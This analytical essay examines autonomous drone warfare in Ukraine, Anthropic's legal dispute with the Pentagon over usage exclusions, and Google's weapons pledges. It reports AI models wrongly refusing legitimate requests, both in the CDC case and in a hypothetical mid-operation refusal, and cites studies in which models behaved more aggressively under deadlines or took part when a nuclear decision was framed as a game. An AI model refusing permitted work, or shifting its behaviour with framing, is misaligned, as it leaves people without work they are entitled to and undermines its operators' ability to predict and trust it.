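War also has no equivalent of the exchange, which can halt trading for everyone at once so that nobody gains an advantage. Scharre points out that nobody can call "time out" when automated forces start to escalate, and in Foreign Policy (2018) he calls the possible result a "flash war". A commander who grounds her drones leaves her troops exposed until the enemy does the same, and she would need a way to verify that it had. Scharre observes that if the Soviet government had used its hotline during the 1983 alert to ask Washington whether it had launched missiles, Washington would have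 denied a launch even if it had ordered one. Financial errors are also easier to reverse than a strike, which cannot be undone. Exchanges cancelled some of the flash-crash trades, and most prices had recovered by 3:08 that afternoon.

A commander can still limit how her own side responds. In the example of the mistaken drone attack, the exchange grows only if the product of the two sides' average responses to each attack is greater than one. If her system answers each attack with an average of 0.5 attacks and the enemy's still answers with 1.5, the product is 0.75 and the exchange ends after about 10 attacks, compared with nearly 10,000 in 10 minutes. She would have to leave some attacks unanswered, and the exchange would still grow if the enemy answered each attack with three.

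## Drones in Ukraine: the military case for removing the human link

A commander needs a communications link to drones to approve each attack or halt a fleet. In Ukraine, both armies constantly try to cut that link, so drone makers have automated part of the pilot's job on the drone itself. Their reasons for doing this are the strongest military case against requiring a human in the loop.

### How jamming cuts the link

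Most small attack drones in the war are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video from the drone's camera. The video and the pilot's commands usually travel by radio. A jammer drowns out these signals by broadcasting powerful noise on the same frequencies.

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes portable Russian jammers that protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment. A drone comes within their range in the last seconds of its flight, when the pilot most needs to steer. Larger jammers cover much wider areas, and Ukraine's jammers often interfere with its own drones. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, and delays of two or three seconds make a moving vehicle hard to hit.

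### Finishing an attack that a pilot has chosen

Onboard guidance lets a drone complete an attack without a link to its pilot. With the VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system, the pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the video and switches on the lock, after which the software steers. The pilot can still make small corrections while the link works, but the attack continues if the link fails.

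NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company whose software takes over from the pilot for the last 500 metres of flight. The pilot picked out an old car that a colleague was driving along a dirt road, waited for a red flash to show that the drone had locked on, and let go of the control stick. The drone flew itself to the car. One algorithm tracks the target in the picture while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline as the target moves.

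The pilot has chosen that car, so a human is in the loop. A drone that picks its own target can use much the same camera and computer, but its software also has to find objects, classify them and choose one.

### What each side has used

Both armies now use large numbers of drones with lock-on guidance. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, estimated in Breaking Defense (2025) that the military wanted to raise the share to at least half in 2025. According to National Security Journal, the Institute for the Study of War, another Washington think tank, found that both sides struggled with such drones in 2024 and early 2025. The newsletter Trench Art dates their large-scale use to 2025 for short-range FPV drones and 2026 for longer-range ones.

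CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that every mass-produced version of Russia's Molniya, a cheap foam-and-plywood drone, has basic lock-on guidance. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of one version in September 2025.

The evidence on drones that choose their own targets is thinner. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" used one such drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian specialists who examined captured V2Us found a small Nvidia computer and software for recognising vehicles, infrastructure and people. Those from June and July 2025 contained mobile-network modems, but those from October and November had no communications equipment. CSIS also describes an attack in May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled and attacked. CSIS treats this as a decision by the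 drones, but the attack came before the first reported V2U without a modem, so an operator may have been involved.

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone flew towards a filling station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and killed three civilians. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that Ukrainian commanders and investigators concluded that operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station and that it then chose its own target, most likely propane tanks. The wreckage had no antenna, and its unencrypted software showed which types of object it could recognise. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers in two similar drones were its own. Meduza's summary, *NYT* (2026), notes that Kramer's article does not show the wreckage of the drone used in this attack.

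Most of this evidence comes from one side in the war. Even if it is all correct, a person chose the filling station, and the software may only have selected which part of it to hit. If the station had no military use, sending the drone there was already unlawful, whatever the software did next.

The best-known claim about Ukraine, that ten drones hunted for targets by themselves near the town of Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, has weaker support. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) traces it to one drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who said the drones cut their communications before the hunt. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) gives the reported toll as two Russian soldiers. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and officially does not field such weapons. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to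 kill Russian soldiers* reports that Ukraine bans drones from targeting people autonomously in the final stage of an attack, though officials have discussed relaxing the ban.

*Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026) reports a more recent test. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had just lost his post as defence minister, confirmed to Kramer that a drone that chooses targets with no radio link had carried out strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea. He said Ukraine had not mass-produced it.

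Trench Art's *More Of Ukraine's A.I. Drones Roam Deeper Into The Russian Logistical Zone* (2026) reports that Ukrainian Hornet drones "autonomously hunt" for supply trucks up to 100 miles from the front. The phrase does not establish that the drones choose which trucks to attack. CSIS warns that Ukrainians often call a drone autonomous when it only navigates or tracks a target on its own. No published evidence shows either army using drones that choose their own targets on anything like the scale of drones with lock-on guidance. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, June 2026) still described pilots manually flying Ukraine's drones to their targets.

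### How far to trust the hit rates

The most quoted figures come from Bondar's study for CSIS. She writes that onboard guidance raises the share of attacks that reach their target from about 10–20% to about 70–80%, and that several interviewees from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent of a similar rise, from 20% to 80%, in preliminary results from one brigade that used his products. *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets*, published by the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, repeats a claim that the technology makes inexperienced operators up to four times more effective.

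These sources make, use or promote the drones. None of the figures comes with the number of flights, the strength of the jamming, or any sign that the same pilots attacked similar targets with and without guidance. CSIS also reports that highly skilled pilots typically hit 30–50% of the time without guidance. Against that baseline, guidance would multiply the hit rate by 1.4 to 2.7. A "hit" can also mean striking a tank without destroying it.

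CSIS adds that guided attacks often need only one or two drones per target, down from eight or nine, but this follows from the hit rates and is not separate evidence. Manufacturers told CSIS that the VGI-9 can hit vehicles travelling at up to 80 km/h, but Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks.

The claim that guidance helps is much more credible than the exact figures, because guidance solves a problem that pilots clearly have. One pilot told Reuters that without it he could not have hit what appeared to be a tank 20 kilometres away (*Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, 2025). A brigade could measure the benefit by having its pilots use the target lock on a random half of their flights.

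### Cost, and drones per pilot

The Fourth Law's module costs about $50 to $100. If it raised the price of a drone from $500 to $600, it would pay for itself by raising the hit rate by a fifth, for example from 40% to 48%. Armies would therefore have reason to buy it even if its makers greatly exaggerate its effect.

More elaborate systems cost more, and National Security Journal quotes a sceptic who would "rather have three standard drones than one with onboard AI." A novice who hits 15% of the time has a 39% chance of at least one hit with three ordinary drones, well below the 75% claimed for one guided drone. A skilled pilot who hits 40% of the time has a 78% chance. But these figures assume the attempts are independent, and a jammer beside the target could stop all three.

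Lock-on guidance barely increases the number of drones one pilot can handle, because someone still has to fly each drone most of the way to its target. If the flight takes 15 minutes and the software handles the last 18 seconds, it saves 2% of the pilot's time. The Institute for the Study of War relays a Russian industry claim that AI lets one operator control several FPV drones by switching between them. Azhnyuk hopes full autonomy could multiply Ukraine's FPV forces "by a factor of 100".

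Much of that gain would come from automating the flight to the target area, which does not require software to choose the target. If drones flew there by themselves and each needed a pilot for only 30 seconds, one pilot could in theory approve 30 attacks in 15 minutes. He would have no pause between decisions and little more time for each than the 20 seconds the Lavender reviewer described spending on a name.

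### When a weapon needs a link

The first military objection to a strict rule is that an enemy can disable any weapon that must wait for a person's approval. How serious this is depends on the rule. A drone with lock-on guidance can comply with a rule that a person must approve each target, as long as the approval comes before the link fails. But if a person must be able to stop the attack until impact, a radio-controlled drone cannot comply once it is jammed.

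A fibre-optic drone can meet even the stricter rule. It trails a thin glass cable that carries the video and the pilot's commands, so there is no radio link to jam and the pilot stays in control until impact. National Security Journal reports that both armies shifted towards these drones when early AI guidance disappointed them. But CSIS says the cable adds weight, reduces the payload and limits endurance. In June 2025 Euromaidan Press' *Russo-Ukrainian war, day 1204* reported that Russian soldiers had brought down a fibre-optic drone by cutting its cable with scissors, though it doubted that they could use this defence widely.

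No cable would reach a target hundreds of kilometres away, but people can choose a fixed target, such as an oil refinery, before launch. The final approach of Ukraine's long-range Lyutyi drone is also largely manual. One of its operators told CSIS about following a 15-to-20-page plan to attack a target more than 1,250 kilometres away. Ukrainian officials would not explain how they maintain contact with the drone.

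The objection is strongest for moving targets far behind the front. A planner cannot predict where a supply truck will be, and jamming may prevent a pilot from seeing it when the drone arrives. Requiring human approval would sometimes let the truck escape.

Operators' safety is another reason to remove them. RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield* reports that Russia formed a unit called Rubicon to hunt Ukrainian drone operators. Fedorov first wanted to let operators work from any city in Ukraine, with autonomy as a later stage. Remote operation would protect operators and keep them in control, but it would give them a longer link to defend.

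### When the enemy ignores the rule

Azhnyuk told NPR that if Russia lets AI make decisions in attack and Ukraine refuses to do so in defence, Ukraine will lose and have no chance to argue about ethics afterwards. He says machines decide in microseconds, while human control takes minutes, hours or even days.

He has a commercial interest in this argument, but the V2U and the Zaporizhzhia attack suggest that his worry about Russia is reasonable. His point about speed is less convincing for attacks on ground targets, since a drone that takes 15 minutes to reach a truck gains little from choosing it in a microsecond. Speed matters more when shooting down incoming drones, but even there a person can still make the decision. Ukrinform's *New Ukrainian drone system automates 95% of Shahed interceptions* describes an interceptor that Ukraine has tested in combat against Russia's long-range Shahed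 drones. An operator selects the target and authorises the attack, and the system does nearly everything else.

It is also unclear how much Russia gains from breaking the rule. There are no published hit rates for the V2U. CSIS attributes Russia's effectiveness with drones mainly to simple, cheap systems it can mass-produce, such as the Molniya. These drones usually follow a target that an operator has selected, so Ukraine could match their guidance under a rule requiring human approval.

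If one side could launch 100 target-choosing drones for every drone that the other side's pilots could supervise, few governments would accept defeat to keep a rule that their enemy ignored. Ukraine's discussions about relaxing its own ban reflect that pressure. But an enemy's violations do not release an army from its duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. At most, they justify removing human approval where software can make that distinction without it, and neither side has published evidence that its software can do so.

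### Whether better guidance spares civilians

Some experts go further and argue that future weapons should be required to have AI. According to Kramer, they reason that an AI-guided weapon can check what is at the target before it strikes, whereas an unguided bomb or ordinary shell hits whatever is there. If 85% of drones miss, many warheads land where the pilot did not intend. Guidance that halved the misses could protect people near a legitimate target.

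The published hit rates measure whether a drone reaches the chosen object, not whether that object is a lawful target. CSIS explains that the Molniya's basic guidance follows a moving shape that stands out from its background, without recognising what the shape is. It would follow a school bus just as it would a tank, so the people on the bus are protected only if the pilot decides not to lock on to it.

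This argument therefore supports better guidance after a person has chosen the target. To justify removing the person, advocates would need to show that target-choosing software attacks fewer civilians than pilots do under the same conditions. Nobody has published such a comparison from Ukraine. Mistakes would also be harder to investigate, because a drone with no data link may leave no operator log or video, according to Small Wars Journal. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could read the target types because the software was unencrypted. Ukraine encrypts its own drone software to stop Russia from copying it, which would also hinder an outside investigator.

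### How long an approval should last

A rule for these drones must specify whether approving a target before the link fails counts as human control. It seems reasonable to count it if the pilot has seen the particular target and the remaining flight is short. The length of the flight matters because the pilot can't act on a fresh judgement after the link fails. In the Geneva talks, Norway wanted people to keep that ability.

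CSIS reports that drones recognise targets from an average of 1 kilometre away in combat and up to 2 kilometres in good conditions. It also reports that one system can operate autonomously from up to 3 kilometres away. The table assumes a drone speed of 100 km/h.

| Distance when the link fails | Time to hit a parked vehicle | Time to catch one driving away at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 18 seconds | 36 seconds |
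| 1 km | 36 seconds | 72 seconds |
| 2 km | 72 seconds | 2 minutes 24 seconds |
| 3 km | 1 minute 48 seconds | 3 minutes 36 seconds |

In the longest chase, the vehicle travels another 3 kilometres after the pilot can no longer control the attack. A truck that was on an empty road when the pilot approved the attack may be in a village when the drone explodes. The software may also lose the truck behind a bus and start following the bus.

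A rule could deal with both problems by limiting each approval to one object for a set time. Forty seconds would be enough for The Fourth Law's last 500 metres, even if the truck were driving away. The rule could allow two minutes for a parked gun in open country if someone had checked the surroundings. If the drone lost its target or ran out of time, it would have to disarm itself instead of looking for another target. The pilot's station could also save the video up to the moment of approval, so investigators would have a record of what the pilot saw.

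The right times would depend on the drone and the terrain, but an approval lasting an hour would leave the choice of target to the drone. In an hour the drone could search a whole supply road, and the pilot could only approve "trucks", without having seen the one it would hit. Civilians on the road would then have to rely for protection on the limits on area, duration and number of attacks that governments discussed in Geneva.

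## Anthropic and the Pentagon: what happened when one supplier refused

An army can decide how long an approval lasts and what a weapon may attack, but a company that supplies the software can also try to set limits by refusing to sell it for some purposes. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, refused to let the Pentagon use its models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Trump administration responded by trying to cut the company off from all federal work. Two federal courts have since reached opposite conclusions about whether the Pentagon could lawfully label it a security risk.

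### From a contract to a deadline

Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through Anthropic's partner companies. Pentagon officials vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

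Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. It permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, for example, but it always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not enforce the policy technically, because it could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. It would probably have learned of a violation only if somebody reported it.

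In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to accept an "all lawful uses" clause, which would let the military and its contractors use Claude for anything the law permits. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into all Pentagon contracts for AI services.

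Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft terms with Under Secretary Emil Michael from December to early March. Amodei wrote that his proposals reflected what Anthropic knew about how its models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing how the military operates. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account the government does not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from certain government systems and contracts. He also threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security under the Defense Production Act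 and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He said that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree, and that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do."

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence.

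Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. That morning Michael, who had just described Anthropic in a memo as an "unacceptable national security threat", emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

### What Anthropic did and did not refuse

Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, which leaves room to lift the exclusion for a later model. It objected to surveillance because, it argued, AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and a more accurate model would not solve that problem.

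But reliability may not have been Amodei's only concern about weapons. In a January essay, he called for "bright red lines" on both subjects to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". If he fears what a government might do with an army of obedient machines, making them more reliable could increase the danger.

The weapons exclusion was also fairly narrow, because it left Anthropic free to help choose targets as long as people made the final decisions. The United States began its strikes on Iran the day after Trump's order, using the Maven targeting system, in which Claude reportedly ranked targets. Anthropic's two exclusions would not stop an officer from approving a list of names at 20 seconds each, as one Israeli officer described doing with Lavender. It is also unclear whether "lethal autonomous warfare" includes the use of weapons with a human on the loop.

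### Why there were two lawsuits

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes. One, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the defence secretary exclude suppliers from sensitive Pentagon systems. The other, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains. Hickey explains on the legal site Lawfare that a company excluded under the 2018 law can challenge the exclusion directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic did so on 9 March and sued over the other designation in California the same day.

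Two courts reached different outcomes within two weeks. On 26 March, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the government's measures in an *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the D.C. Circuit judges' reasoning, which weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

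### Judge Lin's ruling of 27 August

Under section 3252, the danger has to come from an "adversary" who might sabotage a national security system, add harmful functions to it or undermine it in some other way. Lin held that Congress meant covert acts, such as planting malicious code. Anthropic had openly argued for a contract term, and she thought that stubborn bargaining did not make a supplier a potential enemy.

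Lin then looked for evidence that Anthropic might sabotage its product. Michael had warned in his memo that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during fighting. But Anthropic provided evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. An installed model does not change by itself, and the Pentagon and its contractors test each new one before approving it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin replied that many defence software suppliers could do the same, and noted that the government had conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model.

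The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth had to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered, but he mentioned none in his letters. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating the contract.

Finally, Lin found that the government had violated the Constitution by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism and by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. Her ruling also covered Trump's ban, as far as agencies had carried it out, and Hegseth's order to contractors. The government conceded that it had no legal basis for Hegseth's order. The Pentagon could still end its dealings with Anthropic by lawful means.

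### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

The D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Whitford (2026) reports in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* that Henderson had used the phrase "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

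Stanciuc (2026), in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the court's majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude posed a risk. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. It also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation abroad.

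The results seem to differ mainly because of the wording of the statutes. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes Anthropic's account of the majority opinion. Section 4713 contains the words "otherwise manipulate", which the majority took to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The Pentagon therefore had to show only that the company's restrictions could interfere with how Claude worked, not that Anthropic had any hostile purpose.

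| | Section 3252: Judge Lin | Section 4713: D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a risk | Covert sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Control over how the product works, whatever the motive |
| Evidence about Anthropic | No reason to expect sabotage | Claude's refusals and the contract limits posed a real risk |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
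| Notice | Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand | Anthropic had prompt notice and a fair chance to object |
| Missed procedural steps | Serious | Harmless |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful |

The two courts looked at much the same events and judged them differently. The wording of the statutes cannot explain the whole disagreement, because whether Hegseth meant to punish Anthropic for speaking out should not depend on which statute he used.

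Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports the company's argument that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor." The worry is reasonable, because a company that sells the army navigation software might build it to reject routes its engineers have not tested, which is also a form of control over how the product works. If motive does not matter, such a company would have to rely largely on the secretary's restraint.

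The government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The section 4713 designation stands unless the court overturns it.

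### Who should decide what the military may do

The Pentagon's broadest argument is about democracy. Voters choose the president and Congress, and Congress writes the laws that limit what soldiers and spies may do, but the public had no vote on Anthropic's usage policy. Katsas wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the technology's risks.

This argument should also concern people who like Anthropic's two exclusions, because another supplier might choose very different ones. Suppose a satellite company cut off an army's communications during an offensive because its owner sympathised with the enemy. Few people would say the owner was entitled to decide the battle's outcome. An army that buys from ten companies could also end up with ten sets of rules, and a commander would have to know which set applied to the software she was using.

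As an example of how a supplier could become involved in operations, Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the exclusions. Under that arrangement, officers in an emergency would have to ask a company for permission to use a weapon.

Anthropic replies that it never wanted to make military decisions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes Amodei saying the exclusions concern "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". That fairly describes a written exclusion that both sides agree to before the Pentagon installs the model, but not an exception that requires a phone call during an operation. If Michael's account is right, Anthropic would have done better to offer no exceptions, or to agree on them in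 advance.

A company that declines to sell something also has much less power than one that interrupts a service an army already depends on. The Pentagon could have bought from another company, and Hegseth said it had many vendors to choose from. The democratic argument supports the Pentagon's right to reject Anthropic's terms, but it gives much less support for punishing a company that has offered to help with the move to a competitor.

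The secretary also does not speak for the whole elected government. Congress wrote section 3252 with conditions that, on Lin's reading, Hegseth ignored. Congress has also left gaps. If no statute specifies how much human control a weapon needs, "all lawful uses" leaves much of the decision to officials who can rewrite their own policies.

The democratic objection is strongest against relying on companies permanently. Anthropic can change its usage policy without a vote or a public hearing, and it cannot see whether the Pentagon complies. Its leaders answer to the company's owners, who may eventually object to losing contracts. A law setting the same limits would have the democratic legitimacy that Anthropic's policy lacks. Amodei seems to accept part of this objection, since CNA reports that he has called for regulation covering all American frontier AI companies.

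### The danger of a refusal in mid-operation

The Pentagon's other main argument is that a restricted model might fail when soldiers need it. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty.

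An air-defence crew might ask a model which of 30 radar tracks to investigate first, and the model might refuse because it misclassifies the question as a request to help kill people. If a missile were a minute away, the crew would have no time to rephrase the question.

Anthropic could not cause this by switching Claude off, because it has no access to installed models, or through its usage policy, which is only a contract. But the training Anthropic gives its models can lead a model to refuse a request. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

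Accepting "all lawful uses" would not have removed this risk. The clause changes what the military may ask for, but the model behaves as it was trained to until someone replaces it. The Pentagon would still have to test for unwanted refusals and keep another way of doing the job.

If a model wrongly refuses one legitimate request in 1,000 and a headquarters sends it 2,000 requests in a day, the chance of at least one wrongful refusal is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. An analyst at a desk can usually rephrase the request or do the work herself, but a drone that has lost its link has nobody to do either. Unexpected refusals are therefore a particularly good reason to keep such a model out of weapons that operate without people, one of the two uses Anthropic excluded.

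### Are frontier models too unreliable?

Anthropic's reliability claim is plausible, but the company gave no error rate to support it in the passages of its correspondence that Lin describes. She did record as undisputed that models like Claude can produce answers that diverge from their developers' goals, and that this is riskier when the models act with little supervision.

The 2026 experiments on nuclear decisions give the claim some indirect support. In Kenneth Payne's simulated crises, a deadline made GPT-5.2 far more aggressive. In another study, models that had refused direct questions about nuclear weapons took part when the decision was presented as a move in a game. Both results suggest that a model's behaviour in one setting can be a poor guide to its behaviour in another, which would be a serious defect for a commander who has to predict what a weapon will do.

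However, neither study tested how well models find and attack targets, and neither used Claude Gov. People also behave differently under a deadline. A direct test would show thousands of realistic scenes containing tanks, ambulances and surrendering troops to a model and to soldiers doing the same job, and count the wrong attacks. A model would have to get through about 3,000 scenes without a wrong attack before testers could be 95% confident that its error rate was below one in 1,000. They would have to repeat the test for each new model, because Anthropic replaces its models rather than updating them. The results would still apply only to conditions like those in the test.

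Anthropic says that its government customers had only ever praised Claude's performance, apart from the dispute over restrictions. That record does not settle whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons, because in other government work an analyst can correct a bad summary before anyone acts on it. The strike on the school in Minab is not good evidence for either side while AI's role in it remains unresolved.

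The government's arguments fit Anthropic's claim fairly well. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon says it does not intend to use Claude for either excluded purpose. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers called AI models "staggeringly enormous and opaque" at a hearing in July. If a model is so opaque that the Pentagon's testers could miss deliberate sabotage, they could also miss an accidental flaw that makes it mistake an ambulance for an army truck. Tests good enough to rule out such flaws should also catch many kinds of sabotage.

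Anthropic's claim is about general-purpose models like Claude. A drone that only has to recognise one type of howitzer does not need a general-purpose model, and ships' close-in guns worked automatically long before such models existed. Each army has to test for itself whether these narrower systems are reliable enough.

### What the refusal changed

Anthropic's refusal kept the two exclusions in its own terms, but at a high price. The company told Lin that if the government's measures took effect, its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients would fall by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". These are Anthropic's own estimates, and it had an interest in making them large. But a company that cared only about money would still have signed, because the $200 million agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, and even a loss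 of $2 billion would be 20 times as much.

Trade groups told Lin that their members, who include government contractors, feared being treated as Anthropic was. Industry Trade Associations (2026) also filed a brief supporting Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit, as did employees of OpenAI and Google in a personal capacity. Their employers chose differently, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

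The exclusion was never as complete as Trump and Hegseth announced. In court, government lawyers interpreted the section 3252 designation much more narrowly than Hegseth had in his post. According to a law firm's summary, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they said it would not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers, or even from using it under a general licence to write software for a Pentagon system. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model the company was offering for cyber defence. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it.

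The refusal changed very little for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon could still buy AI elsewhere or build weapons with specialised software. Hegseth's January memo still requires an "any lawful use" provision in the department's AI contracts. The Pentagon's limits on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which it can rewrite, and a Senate bill to make them law has not been enacted. If the full D.C. Circuit sides with Anthropic, the company could again compete for Pentagon work, but the Pentagon could still turn it down because of the same two exclusions.

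## Google and OpenAI: why one company's limits do not bind the others

Google once promised not to build AI for weapons, and OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's objections to autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In 2026 both companies nevertheless agreed to let the Pentagon use their models on classified networks for any lawful purpose.

### Google's pledge and its removal

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon's Project Maven use AI to analyse drone footage. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reports that thousands of employees signed a petition in April asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work. Dozens resigned the next month. According to Digital Trends, the petition had more than 4,000 signatures, and Google had reportedly agreed not to renew the contract.

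On 7 June Pichai published principles that he called "concrete standards". Under them, Google would not design or deploy AI for weapons, or for anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people. It would continue to work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue. Google also declared a "willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time", so it had not promised to keep these limits forever.

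The pledge was easier to apply to a gunsight than to a general-purpose model, because a model that drafts emails and summarises reports does not have injury as its principal purpose. Using such a model to choose targets would probably still have broken the pledge. Maven continued after Google left. By the 2026 war with Iran, Palantir was supplying the Maven Smart System, which included Anthropic's Claude.

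On 4 February 2025, Google removed its list of AI applications it would not pursue (Bloomberg Law, *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles*, 2025). The new text promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" but does not rule out weapons (Jersey Evening Post, 2025). Google executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis explained that the technology had "evolved rapidly" since 2018, and argued in a blog post that democracies should lead in AI development. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had attended President Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier (Fortune, *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, 2025), though the timing does not show why Google acted. In July, the Pentagon's AI office announced contracts worth up to $200 million each for Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI (CDAO, 2025).

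### Google's agreement of April 2026

On 27 April 2026, more than 580 Google employees signed a letter urging Pichai to refuse classified military work, according to The Next Web. Google signed a deal for such work at 4 p.m. the same day, according to a person quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

The agreement lets the Pentagon use Google's Gemini models for "any lawful government purpose". The Next Web quotes a clause under which the Pentagon "should not" use the system for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons or target selection "without appropriate human oversight and control".

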